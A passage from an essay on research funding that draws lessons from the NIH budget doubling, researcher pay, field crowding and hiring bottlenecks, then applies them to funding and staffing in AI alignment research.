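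The budget's growth then slowed to 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and the budget stayed flat for the next two years. By 2007 its purchasing power was 6.6% lower than in 2004 as measured by consumer prices, or 10.9% lower by the research index. The NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, said that even in the worst scenario people had not expected the budget to fall behind inflation.

### What the NIH doubling bought

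The NIH's main grant, the R01, pays for an individual scientist and a team of students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate). Between 1997 and 2003, the number of new R01 projects funded each year rose by 30%, from 3,476 to 4,526. The average grant grew by 59%, from $217,348 to $345,426, not adjusted for inflation. Total funding for new projects therefore doubled, more because grants got larger than because there were more of them.

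Scientists responded by submitting 26% more proposals, so the success rate for new projects rose only from 23.5% to 24.2%. The NIH thought about a quarter was the right proportion to fund, given the quality of the proposals. This is weak evidence that quality held up, because reviewers mostly rank proposals against one another.

Freeman and Van Reenen's figures also separate scientists who had never won an R01 or an equivalent grant from those who had.

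| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time applicants: applications | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| First-time applicants: awards | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| First-time applicants: success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Previously funded: applications | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Previously funded: awards | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Previously funded: success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

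While the NIH's budget doubled, established scientists gained 948 awards a year and newcomers gained 175. By 2006 both groups were receiving fewer awards than before the doubling, although the budget was still more than 50% larger after inflation. The NIH had made its grants bigger and kept them that way after 2003, so it could afford fewer of them.

Scientists who feared losing their laboratories wrote more proposals. A new project needed an average of 1.7 submissions to win an award in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. The success rate of first submissions fell from 17% to 8% over the same period. Each resubmission could delay a project by perhaps a year. The extra writing also left scientists less time to review each other's proposals.

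Something similar happened at the National Science Foundation, a smaller agency, without a surge in funding. It raised its average grant by 72% between 1997 and 2006, partly so that scientists would spend less time applying, but raised the number of grants by only 13%. Proposals rose by 58%, and the success rate fell from 30% to 21%. The share of grant winners who had submitted three or more proposals rose from 18% to 26%.

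Young researchers benefited while the NIH's budget doubled, then suffered much of the harm when the growth ended. The number of postdocs in the biological sciences grew by 18% during the doubling and the number of senior life-science faculty by 13%, but neither grew afterwards. Many of the additional postdocs came from abroad, and about half of the foreign-born ones had earned their doctorates outside the United States, so laboratories filled junior posts partly with people already trained elsewhere. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen thought that no more than 20–30% of those in the 2000s could expect to.

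The average age at which scientists won their first R01 was already rising before the doubling. It went from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005, and Freeman and Van Reenen don't blame the surge for it. They criticize the NIH for not using its large budget increase to improve the prospects of younger scientists.

### Whether more money produced more science

Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the doubling of the NIH budget raised scientific output. Biomedical publications from American laboratories grew steadily after 1999, with no jump. Biology and medicine received a larger share of the money but did not produce a larger share of American papers. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, which compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed one. Winning made only a small difference to how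 much a scientist published, though the difference was greater for younger scientists.

None of this comes close to showing that the money was wasted. Nobody knows how many papers American biologists would have published without the doubling, and a count of papers doesn't measure any change in their quality. Jacob and Lefgren's comparison is also limited, because a good scientist who narrowly misses one grant can often find another, whereas a whole field that loses its funding can't. Freeman and Van Reenen accept that the money may have paid for more and better science, and say that most scientists believe it did.

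*Public R&D Investment and Private Sector Patenting* (Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, 2019) gives stronger evidence that NIH money has useful results. It relies on an oddity in how the NIH chooses projects, which Myers describes in an appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*. A panel of specialists in one branch of science, such as bacterial disease, reviews each application. The application then competes for money against others sent to the same institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, even if panels in quite different branches reviewed them. Two equally promising areas can therefore receive different sums, depending on which other applications went to the same institute that year.

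Most studies of research funding struggle to isolate its effect because funders give more to areas they expect to do well. A simple comparison would therefore credit the money with successes that would have happened anyway. Azoulay and colleagues addressed this problem by using differences in funding that had little to do with an area's promise. They found that additional NIH funding led to more patents by pharmaceutical and biotechnology firms.

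Azoulay and colleagues' result is compatible with Freeman and Van Reenen's. Patents can follow grants by many years, and a firm may build on a discovery that adds only one paper to the count. Azoulay and colleagues also compared areas that received more money under the ordinary rules with areas that received less, so their method can't show how much of a general increase would be lost to higher pay or hurried hiring, which affect every area at once.

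Economists have since become fairly confident that extra research money is worth spending on average. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) refers to growing evidence of significant returns, but adds that differences between researchers have been hard to measure. A funder choosing whom to support needs to know those differences, because many grants can have poor returns even when the average is good.

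### The cost of growing fast and then stopping

Freeman and Van Reenen think that the NIH would have got more from its money by spreading the increase over a longer period. They borrow a model that economists use for factories and machines. If *K* is the number of working scientists, *I* the number who enter each year and δ the fraction who leave, then

*K*(*t*) = *I*(*t*) + (1 − δ) × *K*(*t* − 1).

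Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5% leave each year, so it needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To double in five years by adding 200 scientists a year, it must take on 250 newcomers in the first year and 290 in the fifth. When growth stops in the sixth year, it needs only 100. Openings fall by about two-thirds even though nobody has cut the budget, and the people who trained during the boom must compete for those that remain. If the field doubles over ten years instead, openings peak at 195 a year and then fall by about half.

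Freeman and Van Reenen also assume that disruption rises faster than growth. They suggest that building five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one. If the yearly cost of disruption rises with the square of the number of scientists added that year, doubling the number of scientists in five years costs twice as much in total as doubling it in ten. This relationship is a standard modelling assumption that they did not measure at the NIH, though they cite studies that found higher adjustment costs for research than for other kinds of investment.

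Much of the harm at the NIH came from the cut in real terms after 2003, which a more patient funder could have avoided. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a small amount to every grant, which universities would save in a fund to support researchers when budgets level off. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter version of their argument in Issues in Science and Technology, they allow that sharp increases are sometimes better than gradual growth.

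### How much goes into higher pay

New money can also go toward raising the salaries of people who were already doing research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, noted that most research spending is pay. Training a scientist takes years, so when a government suddenly wants more research, employers mostly bid up the pay of existing scientists.

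He tested this with wages from the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. Government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defence. Postrel notes in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* that, in the same results, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not. A general rise in engineers' pay would have reached both groups.

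Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what government research spending achieves may be 30–50% too high. By raising scientists' pay, the spending also makes them more expensive for firms that receive no government money, so some of the research the government buys replaces research that firms would have done.

How much a field loses this way depends on how readily people respond to better pay. Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, *e*, which is the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1%. If a funder doubles a field's budget and spends all of it on salaries, the number of researchers grows by a factor of 2^(*e*/(1+*e*)), and higher pay uses up the rest of the money. The values below are illustrative and are not taken from Goolsbee.

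| Elasticity of supply | Researchers after the budget doubles | Pay after the budget doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 times | 2.00 times |
| 0.5 | 1.26 times | 1.59 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times |
| 3 | 1.68 times | 1.19 times |
| 10 | 1.88 times | 1.07 times |

The supply of scientists usually responds more to pay over ten years than over one, because students notice which careers pay well. Freeman and Van Reenen make the same point about the NIH, where higher wages would presumably attract more talent into science in the long run. Some of the money that seems lost to higher wages in the first year may therefore bring in recruits later. Goolsbee's evidence also covers the whole United States, whose government was a very large employer of physicists. A small employer in a large labour market affects pay much less.

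### Paying scientists to change subject

A funder who can't wait for students could try to attract scientists from other subjects. Myers estimated what this costs from NIH records of how scientists responded to funding set aside for particular topics. Even a small change of topic took a substantial amount of money. According to the abstract of an early draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a funder had to offer four times as much, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference.

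Those two numbers work out to an ordinary grant of about $330,000 a year, which fits the NIH's averages in the early 2000s. The published abstract no longer includes the fourfold figure, so it is safer to rely on the general finding that switching is expensive. Myers also found that the scientists who applied for the targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

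The price may be high partly because funders rarely pay for the work of changing subjects. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, an essay about this research, Myers (2019) wrote that he knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change what their laboratory worked on. Funders expect new results from almost every grant, so a scientist who needs a year to learn a new subject must find the time elsewhere or propose something close to her existing work.

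Scientists can also switch topics quickly when they want to, without needing a grant four times as large. Researchers published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and within months people from many branches of biology, medicine and the social sciences were studying COVID-19. Regulators authorised the first vaccines before the end of the year.

Money was only one of the reasons scientists moved into COVID-19 research. They could see that the work was urgent, and lockdowns had interrupted many of their other projects. Most could also use methods they already knew. Epidemiologists could apply their experience of modelling influenza, and vaccine developers could draw on years of research into related coronaviruses. Vaccine developers also had a clear test of success, which was whether vaccinated people in a trial fell ill less often. The pandemic shows that scientists will change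 topic quickly when their skills transfer and they believe in the purpose. It provides less evidence about whether they would take up an unfamiliar kind of problem in return for a grant, or stay with it for a decade.

### Who joins when a field grows

The United States gained research capacity by expanding its research workforce, even though later recruits contributed less each. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of American researchers has roughly halved since 1960, but the share of the workforce doing research tripled over the same period. Three times as many people with 51% of the earlier average ability supply about 1.5 times as much research ability in total.

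The estimate has held up in later work. In the July 2026 appendix to the published version, Ekerdt and Wu put the fall at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. They also looked for signs of it outside earnings data. American inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 43% fewer citations per year of patenting than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year the patents were granted. Scientists and engineers in a survey of young people that began in 1997 had lower and more widely spread test scores than those in an equivalent survey from 1979. Other workers showed no such change.

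Each check has problems. Ekerdt and Wu point out that they cannot fully separate an inventor's ability from experience. Later inventors may also have more to learn before they reach the edge of their field, which would lower their early output without making them less able.

These changes took place gradually over sixty years. Ekerdt and Wu also mention a more sudden change in Denmark, where the government expanded doctoral places from 2002. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato found that the average IQ of people starting doctorates fell substantially during the expansion. IQ is a rough guide to research ability, and the additional students may still have been worth training. But the Danish result suggests that quality can fall soon after a funder creates many places at once.

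More encouragingly, the American data also show that graduates who moved into research from other jobs had been earning more than colleagues who stayed. The spread of college education lowered the average ability of researchers, but selection among graduates slightly raised it, because research took a shrinking share of them.

### Attention in very large fields

A field can also grow until its members can no longer keep up with each other's work. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects to see whether new ideas displace old ones more slowly in years when a subject publishes more papers.

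Chu and Evans found that the most-cited papers become harder to displace as a field publishes more. In a subject that publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers has a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking. At 100,000 papers a year, the correlation is 0.74. Chu and Evans suggest that overwhelmed readers rely on famous papers to make sense of new ones, and that so many new ideas arrive at once that none gets enough attention to spread. Even veteran scholars cite the famous papers more when their field grows.

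They also measured disruption. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the earlier work it drew on, which suggests it has replaced that work. The last column below is their estimated share of highly disruptive papers multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers published in a year | Disruptive papers | Highly disruptive papers (top 5% of all) | Implied number of highly disruptive papers |
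|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The number of highly disruptive papers still rises as fields grow. When a field publishes a hundred times as many papers, it produces about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, which corresponds to an average λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, of about 0.4. Most of the gain comes in the first tenfold increase. Chu and Evans draw a stronger conclusion, that growth may trap large fields in existing ideas. The counts alone can't settle whether they are right, because even many disruptive papers may do little good if nobody has time to read them.

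Citations are also an imperfect record of progress, and Chu and Evans say they cannot rule out explanations other than field size. They write in their supplement that a young field may try many approaches until it finds a fruitful one, and then both grow and cite the same founding papers. They found an effect of size even after accounting for the passage of time, but no one has run an experiment by enlarging some fields at random and leaving others alone.

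### What carries over to alignment research

Alignment research is much smaller than any of these fields and can recruit from a large machine-learning workforce, which makes some of the evidence less worrying. An alignment organisation hiring an engineer to run experiments on language models is a small employer in a large job market. Doubling the number of such jobs should have little effect on engineers' pay, so the lower rows of the pay table are probably the better guide.

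Experienced alignment researchers take years to develop, so more funding barely increases their supply in the short run. A budget increase could therefore pay for many more engineers but hardly any more supervision. The NIH also expanded its workforce partly by hiring trained people from elsewhere, but those postdocs joined laboratories whose heads already knew the subject.

Machine-learning researchers who can keep using the same tools should find it easier to switch to alignment research than Myers's findings suggest. Someone who already studies how neural networks represent information can take up interpretability without starting again. Theoretical work on goals or deception may require more of a change, and an established professor with students and grants has more to give up than a recent graduate. Fellowships, the short paid programmes in which newcomers do research under a mentor,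 make the switch somewhat easier. They are similar to the kind of grant that Myers could not find at the large science agencies.

The fall in average ability is also less of a threat while the field takes only a small fraction of qualified people. The decline Ekerdt and Wu found came from drawing on a much wider share of the population, whereas machine-learning employers have already selected and trained many of the people alignment groups want to hire. Quality could still fall if the people who cared most about alignment, or were best suited to it, joined first. A programme that doubled its intake in a year could also choose worse applicants because it had less time to assess each one.

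The crowding that Chu and Evans describe increases steadily with a field's size, and their estimates already differ markedly between 1,000 and 10,000 papers a year. A small field could therefore become more crowded if it grew several-fold. Alignment researchers also share conferences, journals and readers with the rest of artificial intelligence, already one of the largest subjects in the data, so their papers can get lost among the others.

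The NIH's difficulties after 2003 apply most directly to alignment, because they depend on the pattern of spending and would arise in a field of any size. If alignment fellowships tripled their intake for two years and then stopped growing, many trainees would be looking for jobs that nobody had funded. A donor can reduce that risk by planning for those jobs as well as the training.

Alignment funders would also find it harder to learn from their mistakes. Azoulay and colleagues could judge NIH grants by patents because drug companies have to turn biology into products that work. Alignment has no such independent measure of useful results, and the argument over the NIH doubling shows that papers are a poor substitute. Freeman and Van Reenen had good data on budgets, applications and jobs, but five years after the doubling they still could not tell how much extra science it had produced.

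## What researchers and funders have said is scarce, 2015 to 2026

Since nobody can measure the results of alignment research directly, funders have relied heavily on what people in and around the field say it needs. Well-informed people complained of a shortage of talent in 2015, people to assess projects in 2019, leaders for very large projects in 2021, money in 2023 and senior researchers in 2025. The answers differ partly because circumstances changed, but also because people were describing different organisations and kinds of worker, and some were describing a whole philanthropic movement rather than alignment research.

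### From talent gaps to specific skills

The debate began within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many early members planned to earn high salaries and give much of the money away. In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours argued that too many of them were doing so, because several important problems already had willing donors but too few people with the right skills.

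AI safety was one of its examples. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for research through the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy, the large funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, added $1 million, which it thought was enough to pay for the remaining high-quality proposals. Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had also raised large grants and might not be able to fill all their posts. 80,000 Hours did not expect higher salaries to help much, because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested in the work.

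Some donors held back because they doubted that anyone could make progress on the problem, and they wanted to see a demonstration first. Both this doubt and a shortage of researchers leave money unspent, but training more researchers would only help with the shortage.

80,000 Hours expected the imbalance to grow over the next two to five years. Early-career donors would soon be giving about ten times as much, and Coefficient Giving planned to spend far more, but nothing comparable was about to increase the number of people doing the work.

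By November 2018, 80,000 Hours thought its own phrase "talent gaps" was causing confusion. Its article *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* explained that fields lack particular skills rather than talent in general. Its list for AI included machine-learning researchers who understood alignment and could do field-defining work, and people able to run a non-profit with fewer than 50 staff. The article added that an organisation can lack both money and a rare kind of employee, or lack neither and be limited by overstretched managers or unclear plans, as several organisations said in a 2018 survey.

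The same article gave a reason employers don't simply pay more. Suppose ten people earn the same salary, and an eleventh will join only for 10% more. If the employer has to raise everyone's pay to be fair, hiring the eleventh costs 2.1 times the old salary, and almost half of that goes to existing staff.

### Vetting, megaprojects and the loss of FTX

*EA is vetting-constrained*, posted anonymously in March 2019, blamed a shortage of people to assess new projects for keeping donors' money from capable people who wanted jobs. It estimated that at least 10–20 young organisations could have used both. One group of founders had approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays, and admitted that it lacked the capacity to review the application properly.

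The grantmakers who replied agreed only in part. A manager of a fund for projects that support the movement itself had received fewer applications than expected and could have spent longer on each. The fund accepted about a quarter of them, and about half clearly fell short. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving said that the easy opportunities were gone, so each new grant took more work, such as advising an inexperienced team or making sense of a confusing case.

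In another reply, a commenter said the shortage was of senior experts whom grantmakers consult about difficult proposals. On this account, funders wouldn't remove the delay by hiring more staff, because the new staff would have to consult the same few busy experts, whose time is also needed for research. Another commenter disagreed, noting that venture capitalists invest without being leading experts in each subject.

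In July 2021, 80,000 Hours estimated in *Is effective altruism growing?* that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruist causes. That sum had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, while the number of people committed to the movement had recently grown by 10–20% a year. Much of the new wealth belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

Benjamin Todd, who wrote the estimate for 80,000 Hours, illustrated the gap with round numbers that he acknowledged were invented. A fund of $50 billion could pay out $1 billion a year indefinitely. If the movement had 7,500 members and donors employed 30% of them at $100,000 each, salaries would cost $225 million a year. He called the remaining $775 million a year a funding overhang. These figures cover global health and several other causes, so they are weak evidence about alignment on its own.

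Todd concluded that the movement most needed people who could think of ways to spend large sums, run big projects or assess grants. He especially wanted leaders for "megaprojects" spending over $100 million a year, and would typically have valued one suitable leader as highly as a donor giving at least $3 million a year. *How to turn money into AI safety?*, posted on LessWrong that August, relayed similar reports that a lack of talent, training, vetting or research groups was holding up donors' money for AI safety.

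Todd later decided that describing the situation as an overhang had probably been a mistake. In *The growth of effective altruism*, an 80,000 Hours talk given before FTX failed, he said that plenty of money was available for projects that met funders' standards, but that those standards were still high.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its charitable fund closed after nine months. Todd had warned that the company's value could easily fall by 80%. His figures imply that FTX accounted for about $18 billion of the movement's wealth. Without FTX, the round-number calculation still gives the movement about $415 million a year more than it could use. But researchers need a fund that supports their kind of work and has money to spend that year, because they can't draw on a billionaire's shares directly.

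### The shortage of money in 2023

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) that alignment grantmakers used to tell him they had money left after funding every promising person and project they found. He reported that this had reversed within a month or two. Lightspeed Grants, a new fund, had far more promising applications than it could afford to support, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants, was also short of money.

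Wentworth was relaying casual conversations, and the Long-Term Future Fund was paying for his research. He didn't know whether the funding shortage would last. One possible cause was that alignment had become mainstream and researchers had moved into it faster than donors. He also thought that grants for recruiting and training newcomers now made much less sense to funders. Such grants had earlier been one of the few ways to turn spare money into future projects.

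An evaluator for Lightspeed reported that about 600 applicants had asked for around $150 million. The evaluator had found $15–20 million of grants that met the standard of previous years, and guessed that they would have found another $5–10 million with more time. The fund expected to give away $5–10 million.

Lightspeed needed another $5–15 million to fund the good grants it had already found, and more time to find the rest. Even with unlimited money and time, it would have turned down at least 80% of what applicants asked for. Someone who saw only the rejections could therefore have blamed them entirely on a lack of good people or entirely on a lack of money.

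The prospect of large sums soon returned. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* (2025) anticipated an influx if AI companies kept rising in value, but warned that many projects needed a good founder or good researchers more than money. Its ideas were meant for a time when the best opportunities had run out. It said donors still had much better options.

### What organisations told MATS

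The most detailed evidence comes from two rounds of interviews by MATS, a large fellowship programme. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues drew on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others to sort researchers into three types.

Connectors develop new research directions by linking theory to experiments. Iterators run experiments quickly and use the results to decide what to try next. Amplifiers know enough to contribute to the research, but are most valuable as managers and communicators. Few people fit one type exactly, and experienced researchers often combine them.

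| Type of organisation | Wanted most | Wanted next | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | A long backlog of experiments |
| Technical groups with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers | The founder already supplies the ideas |
| Technical groups with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | More people and projects to manage |
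| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors | Funders preferred work on established directions |

yams and colleagues had set out to check a common claim that the field mainly lacked research leaders. They found it somewhat true, mostly of mid-sized organisations, and even there the ability to manage people often mattered more than original ideas. The smallest groups did not need many managers, and they were generally short of money. Groups started to need managers badly as they approached 20 staff.

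When asked about the limits of hiring more people of the same kind, one of the report's contributors said that many interviewees had wanted about 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. Most of the research programmes could have taken on over 100 Iterators each if not for a lack of managers and, to a lesser extent, money. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team said that managers were the most important people it was trying to hire. The contributor estimated that each new manager makes room for another five to ten Iterators.

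A reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Most small groups are set up to pursue one founder's ideas, so they have little use for a second person with a different vision. The field may still need new ideas, but people who haven't yet started organisations around those ideas have no vacancies to report. The low demand for Connectors therefore reflects what employers wanted in early 2024 and is poor evidence of what a donor should fund.

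John Teichman of MATS Research did another 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025, with hiring managers, research leads and funders. The main complaint was that organisations had many talented junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them. Even where there was money, a senior researcher could take on only so many juniors before supervision got worse. Employers therefore looked for people who could choose their own problems and work alone from the start.

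Employers relied most on having worked with a candidate, or on the word of a trusted colleague who had. Academic references helped little because professors praise all their students. Fellowships helped because a mentor could watch someone work for months, but employers still found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who did well only under close guidance. Teichman also found some larger organisations that had the capacity to grow but could not because of internal limits on staff numbers.

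AI coding tools seemed to be making the problem worse. Experienced engineers noticed when a tool had designed something badly, but juniors often accepted its work and built programs that someone later had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years. Most technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the experiments.

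Both rounds of interviews point to a shortage of supervision, though less obviously in 2024. A group that wants 50 Iterators and ten managers is short of supervisors as well as Iterators. Interviewees still described a shortage of supervision in late 2025, after alignment funding had grown considerably. This fits the view that supervisors, rather than money, limit how fast established organisations can grow. The evidence isn't strong, since Teichman's report summarises impressions and nobody checked how well the 2024 findings had held up.

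### Researchers and everyone else

Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support people entering AI safety, argued in April 2026 that the field was most short of generalists, such as programme managers, operations staff, founders and chiefs of staff. In their experience, research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom no more than five meet the basic requirements.

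Kairos and Constellation blamed the shortage of people in non-research roles on the routes into the field. A few thousand people do research and a few hundred do everything else, and fellowships train mostly researchers. A student who would make a good manager can see a series of programmes leading to a research job, but no similar series leading to management. Kairos and Constellation also believed that additional researchers were contributing less than earlier ones had, especially outside the most able tenth.

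How severe this shortage is depends on what employers require. Kairos and Constellation count applicants as qualified only if they are generally competent, strongly committed to the field's aims and already familiar with AI safety. They accept outsiders for finance, legal and personnel work, but think a programme manager without detailed knowledge of the field would miss good opportunities. In 2024, however, yams and colleagues found that Amplifiers were plentiful in the wider labour market, and that organisations often succeeded in hiring ones who knew little about AI safety.

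If outsiders can learn what they need in a few months, the field is short of training for managers rather than potential managers, and money can pay for training. Employers could test this by hiring some experienced managers from outside the field and comparing them after a year with managers who came up through it.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) compiles what people published about each kind of work in roughly the three years to late April 2026. The table's last column matters as much as its middle one.

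| Kind of work | Reported shortage | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Senior researchers and research managers; juniors are plentiful | MATS interviews and research by the training organisation BlueDot |
| AI security | Information security specialists | A 2023 survey and job advertisements |
| Policy | People with both technical and policy knowledge; experienced political operators | Little public evidence since 2023 |
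| Operations and recruitment into the field | Senior managers; people who know the field well | Employers' posts, a few interviews and unpublished data |
| Grantmaking | Grantmakers | Mostly grantmakers' own accounts |
| Founding and leading organisations | Probably leaders; unclear for founders | Anecdotes |

The review found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders, although people often say so. The shortage of senior operations staff is clearer. Employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the cause, but mostly have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who don't share their aims.

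Readers challenged its remark that almost nobody outside the community had experience of building a field. One pointed out that environmental, labour and religious movements have employed organisers for decades, and that if AI safety groups can't find such people, they may be looking in the wrong places. The author replied that these people exist but are scattered and have no common job title to search for, which makes them expensive to find rather than scarce.

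### Who was asked, and what they stood to gain

Most of this testimony comes from people who run organisations, hire for them or fund them. MATS chose its interviewees from its own knowledge of the field. Neither study set out to interview rejected applicants, or people who had considered starting an organisation and given up. Those people could have said whether money, advice or a supervisor would have changed the outcome.

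Many of the people and organisations making these claims also had a stake in the answer. The 2019 post about vetting came from someone associated with projects that might need those funders' money. Kairos and Constellation used their article to advertise a new three-month programme for generalists. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* was a recruitment notice. MATS trains researchers, and both of its reports ended by inviting donations.

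People with a stake in the answer can still be right, since employers advertise for the people they lack, and someone who notices a gap may well start a programme to fill it. But statements that are inconvenient for the people making them deserve more weight. A fellowship programme does not obviously benefit from reporting that employers are struggling to absorb juniors, or that three months is too short to judge them. Teichman's account of the supervision problem is therefore more believable than his report's general case for better training.

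The sources also overlap. Most of what the 2026 review says about research comes from MATS, and its section on grantmaking relies on Coefficient Giving's staff. Its author, who had been in the field for four months, acknowledged that this could bias the results. The review's agreement with MATS about senior researchers rests largely on the same interviews.

Employers can also say they want more senior people without having to give anything up for them, and almost any manager would like staff who need no supervision. In 2015, 80,000 Hours suggested asking instead how much money an organisation would give up for a particular hire. It had asked four professors of biomedical research how much yearly funding they would trade for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two were in the millions. Such a wide range from four people shows that the method is rough, but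 it does make respondents weigh a hire against money.

### How a shortage can coexist with hundreds of rejections

Suppose an organisation has two senior researchers, each with time to supervise two juniors. It receives 400 applications. Forty applicants would do good work under supervision, and another two could work independently but aren't yet ready to supervise anyone. The organisation hires those two and four of the forty. It has rejected 394 people, 36 of whom could have done good work, and it still needs senior researchers. It could hire two more juniors if it had a third supervisor, but not if it only doubled its budget for junior salaries.

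In practice, the organisation can't easily identify the 42 suitable people. Suppose its tests and interviews pass 90% of suitable applicants and 10% of the others. About 38 suitable people would pass, but so would about 36 unsuitable ones, nearly half the total. An employer with little supervision to spare can't risk many bad hires, so it will prefer someone a trusted colleague has worked with. This fits what employers told MATS Research, and it means that some good applicants are rejected only because nobody in the field knows them.

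Money could help with this part of the problem. Some employers suggested paid four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a longer fellowship would, although participants would produce less research. Such trials might help the organisation find more of the 42, but they would not give it more supervisors.

### Short of money and short of people

Whether researchers or the money to employ them is scarcer can depend on the researchers' seniority. In 2023, a promising junior researcher whose proposal Lightspeed had judged worthwhile but could not afford to fund needed only a grant to start work at once. In late 2025, an organisation with a full budget but no free supervisors could at best have used more money to hire a senior researcher away from another alignment group.

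Money and managers can be scarce at the same time. In early 2024, a group of eight people with a list of experiments but no money to hire could have turned a grant into research fairly quickly, while a group of 20 without a manager could have done much less with the same grant.

Money and senior researchers are also more useful together. Suppose a senior researcher can supervise two juniors. An organisation with money for only one more salary gains one person's work by hiring a senior researcher. If it also has money for two juniors, it gains three people's work. The money for juniors would be of little use without someone to supervise them.

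This helps explain why people's answers kept changing. When donors became richer, as before 2015 and again by 2021, organisations noticed which people they could not hire. When funds ran short in 2023, good applicants waited for grants, and the lack of supervisors mattered less because nobody could pay for more juniors. A donor considering a large gift in 2026 would learn more by asking each organisation who it would hire with another million dollars and who would supervise them.

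## How fast the field can train and place researchers

Counts of how many people work in the field and how many enter it each year depend less on opinion than employers' accounts of what they need do, but they are still rough. Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, and training programmes mostly publish figures about themselves.

### How many people work on AI safety

Stephen McAleese made the best-known counts. For *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he listed the organisations he could find and estimated how many full-time researchers each had, using staff pages, author lists, LinkedIn and answers from employees. He estimated that there were 277 technical researchers (range 99 to 558) and 86 people doing policy and other non-technical work. About 80 of the technical researchers belonged to none of the listed organisations. He found them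 by looking up everyone who had recently posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research.

His update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), gives 604 technical and 500 non-technical workers, counting two half-time people as one. The technical figure includes people who work on AI security or forecasting, so it is too broad as a count of alignment researchers.

The two technical totals imply growth of about 30% a year, while McAleese's fitted curve gives 21%. The curve assumes that every organisation has always been its present size, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This inflates the early years and makes later growth look slower. The 30% figure also has problems, because the 2025 list includes groups that existed in 2022 but were missing from the first count, and it leaves out most independent researchers.

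Both counts are probably too low. A reader extended the trend to about 1,400 people in 2026, and a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, speaking personally, replied that this was likely an underestimate. The grantmaker thought McAleese had missed staff at AI companies and academics whose work bears on safety, and also did not trust his growth model. The company figures look small. McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety researchers and OpenAI had 15, based partly on publications, which would miss people who publish little or work on safety only some of the time.

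Another reader noticed that the 2025 data had also raised McAleese's figures for earlier years. The reader calculated that if McAleese keeps finding people who were already in the field, the true number of technical researchers could be 50–100% higher, or about 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from his changed assumption about how organisations grow. Kairos and Constellation give a still higher figure of a few thousand researchers. Hiring 500 people could be reckless or modest depending on which count is right, because it would nearly double a field of 604 but enlarge one of 3,000 by only a sixth.

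### From application to job

Most newcomers now enter the field through fellowships. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000–2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's count of everyone in the field. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The acceptance rates come from unpublished research by the paper's author, and the fellowship total may double-count people who do two fellowships.

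If a fifth of 2,000 fellows found full-time technical jobs, they would add 400 people to McAleese's count of 604 in one year, about three times the growth rate on his curve. Either the headcounts leave out a large part of the field or most fellows don't go straight into such jobs.

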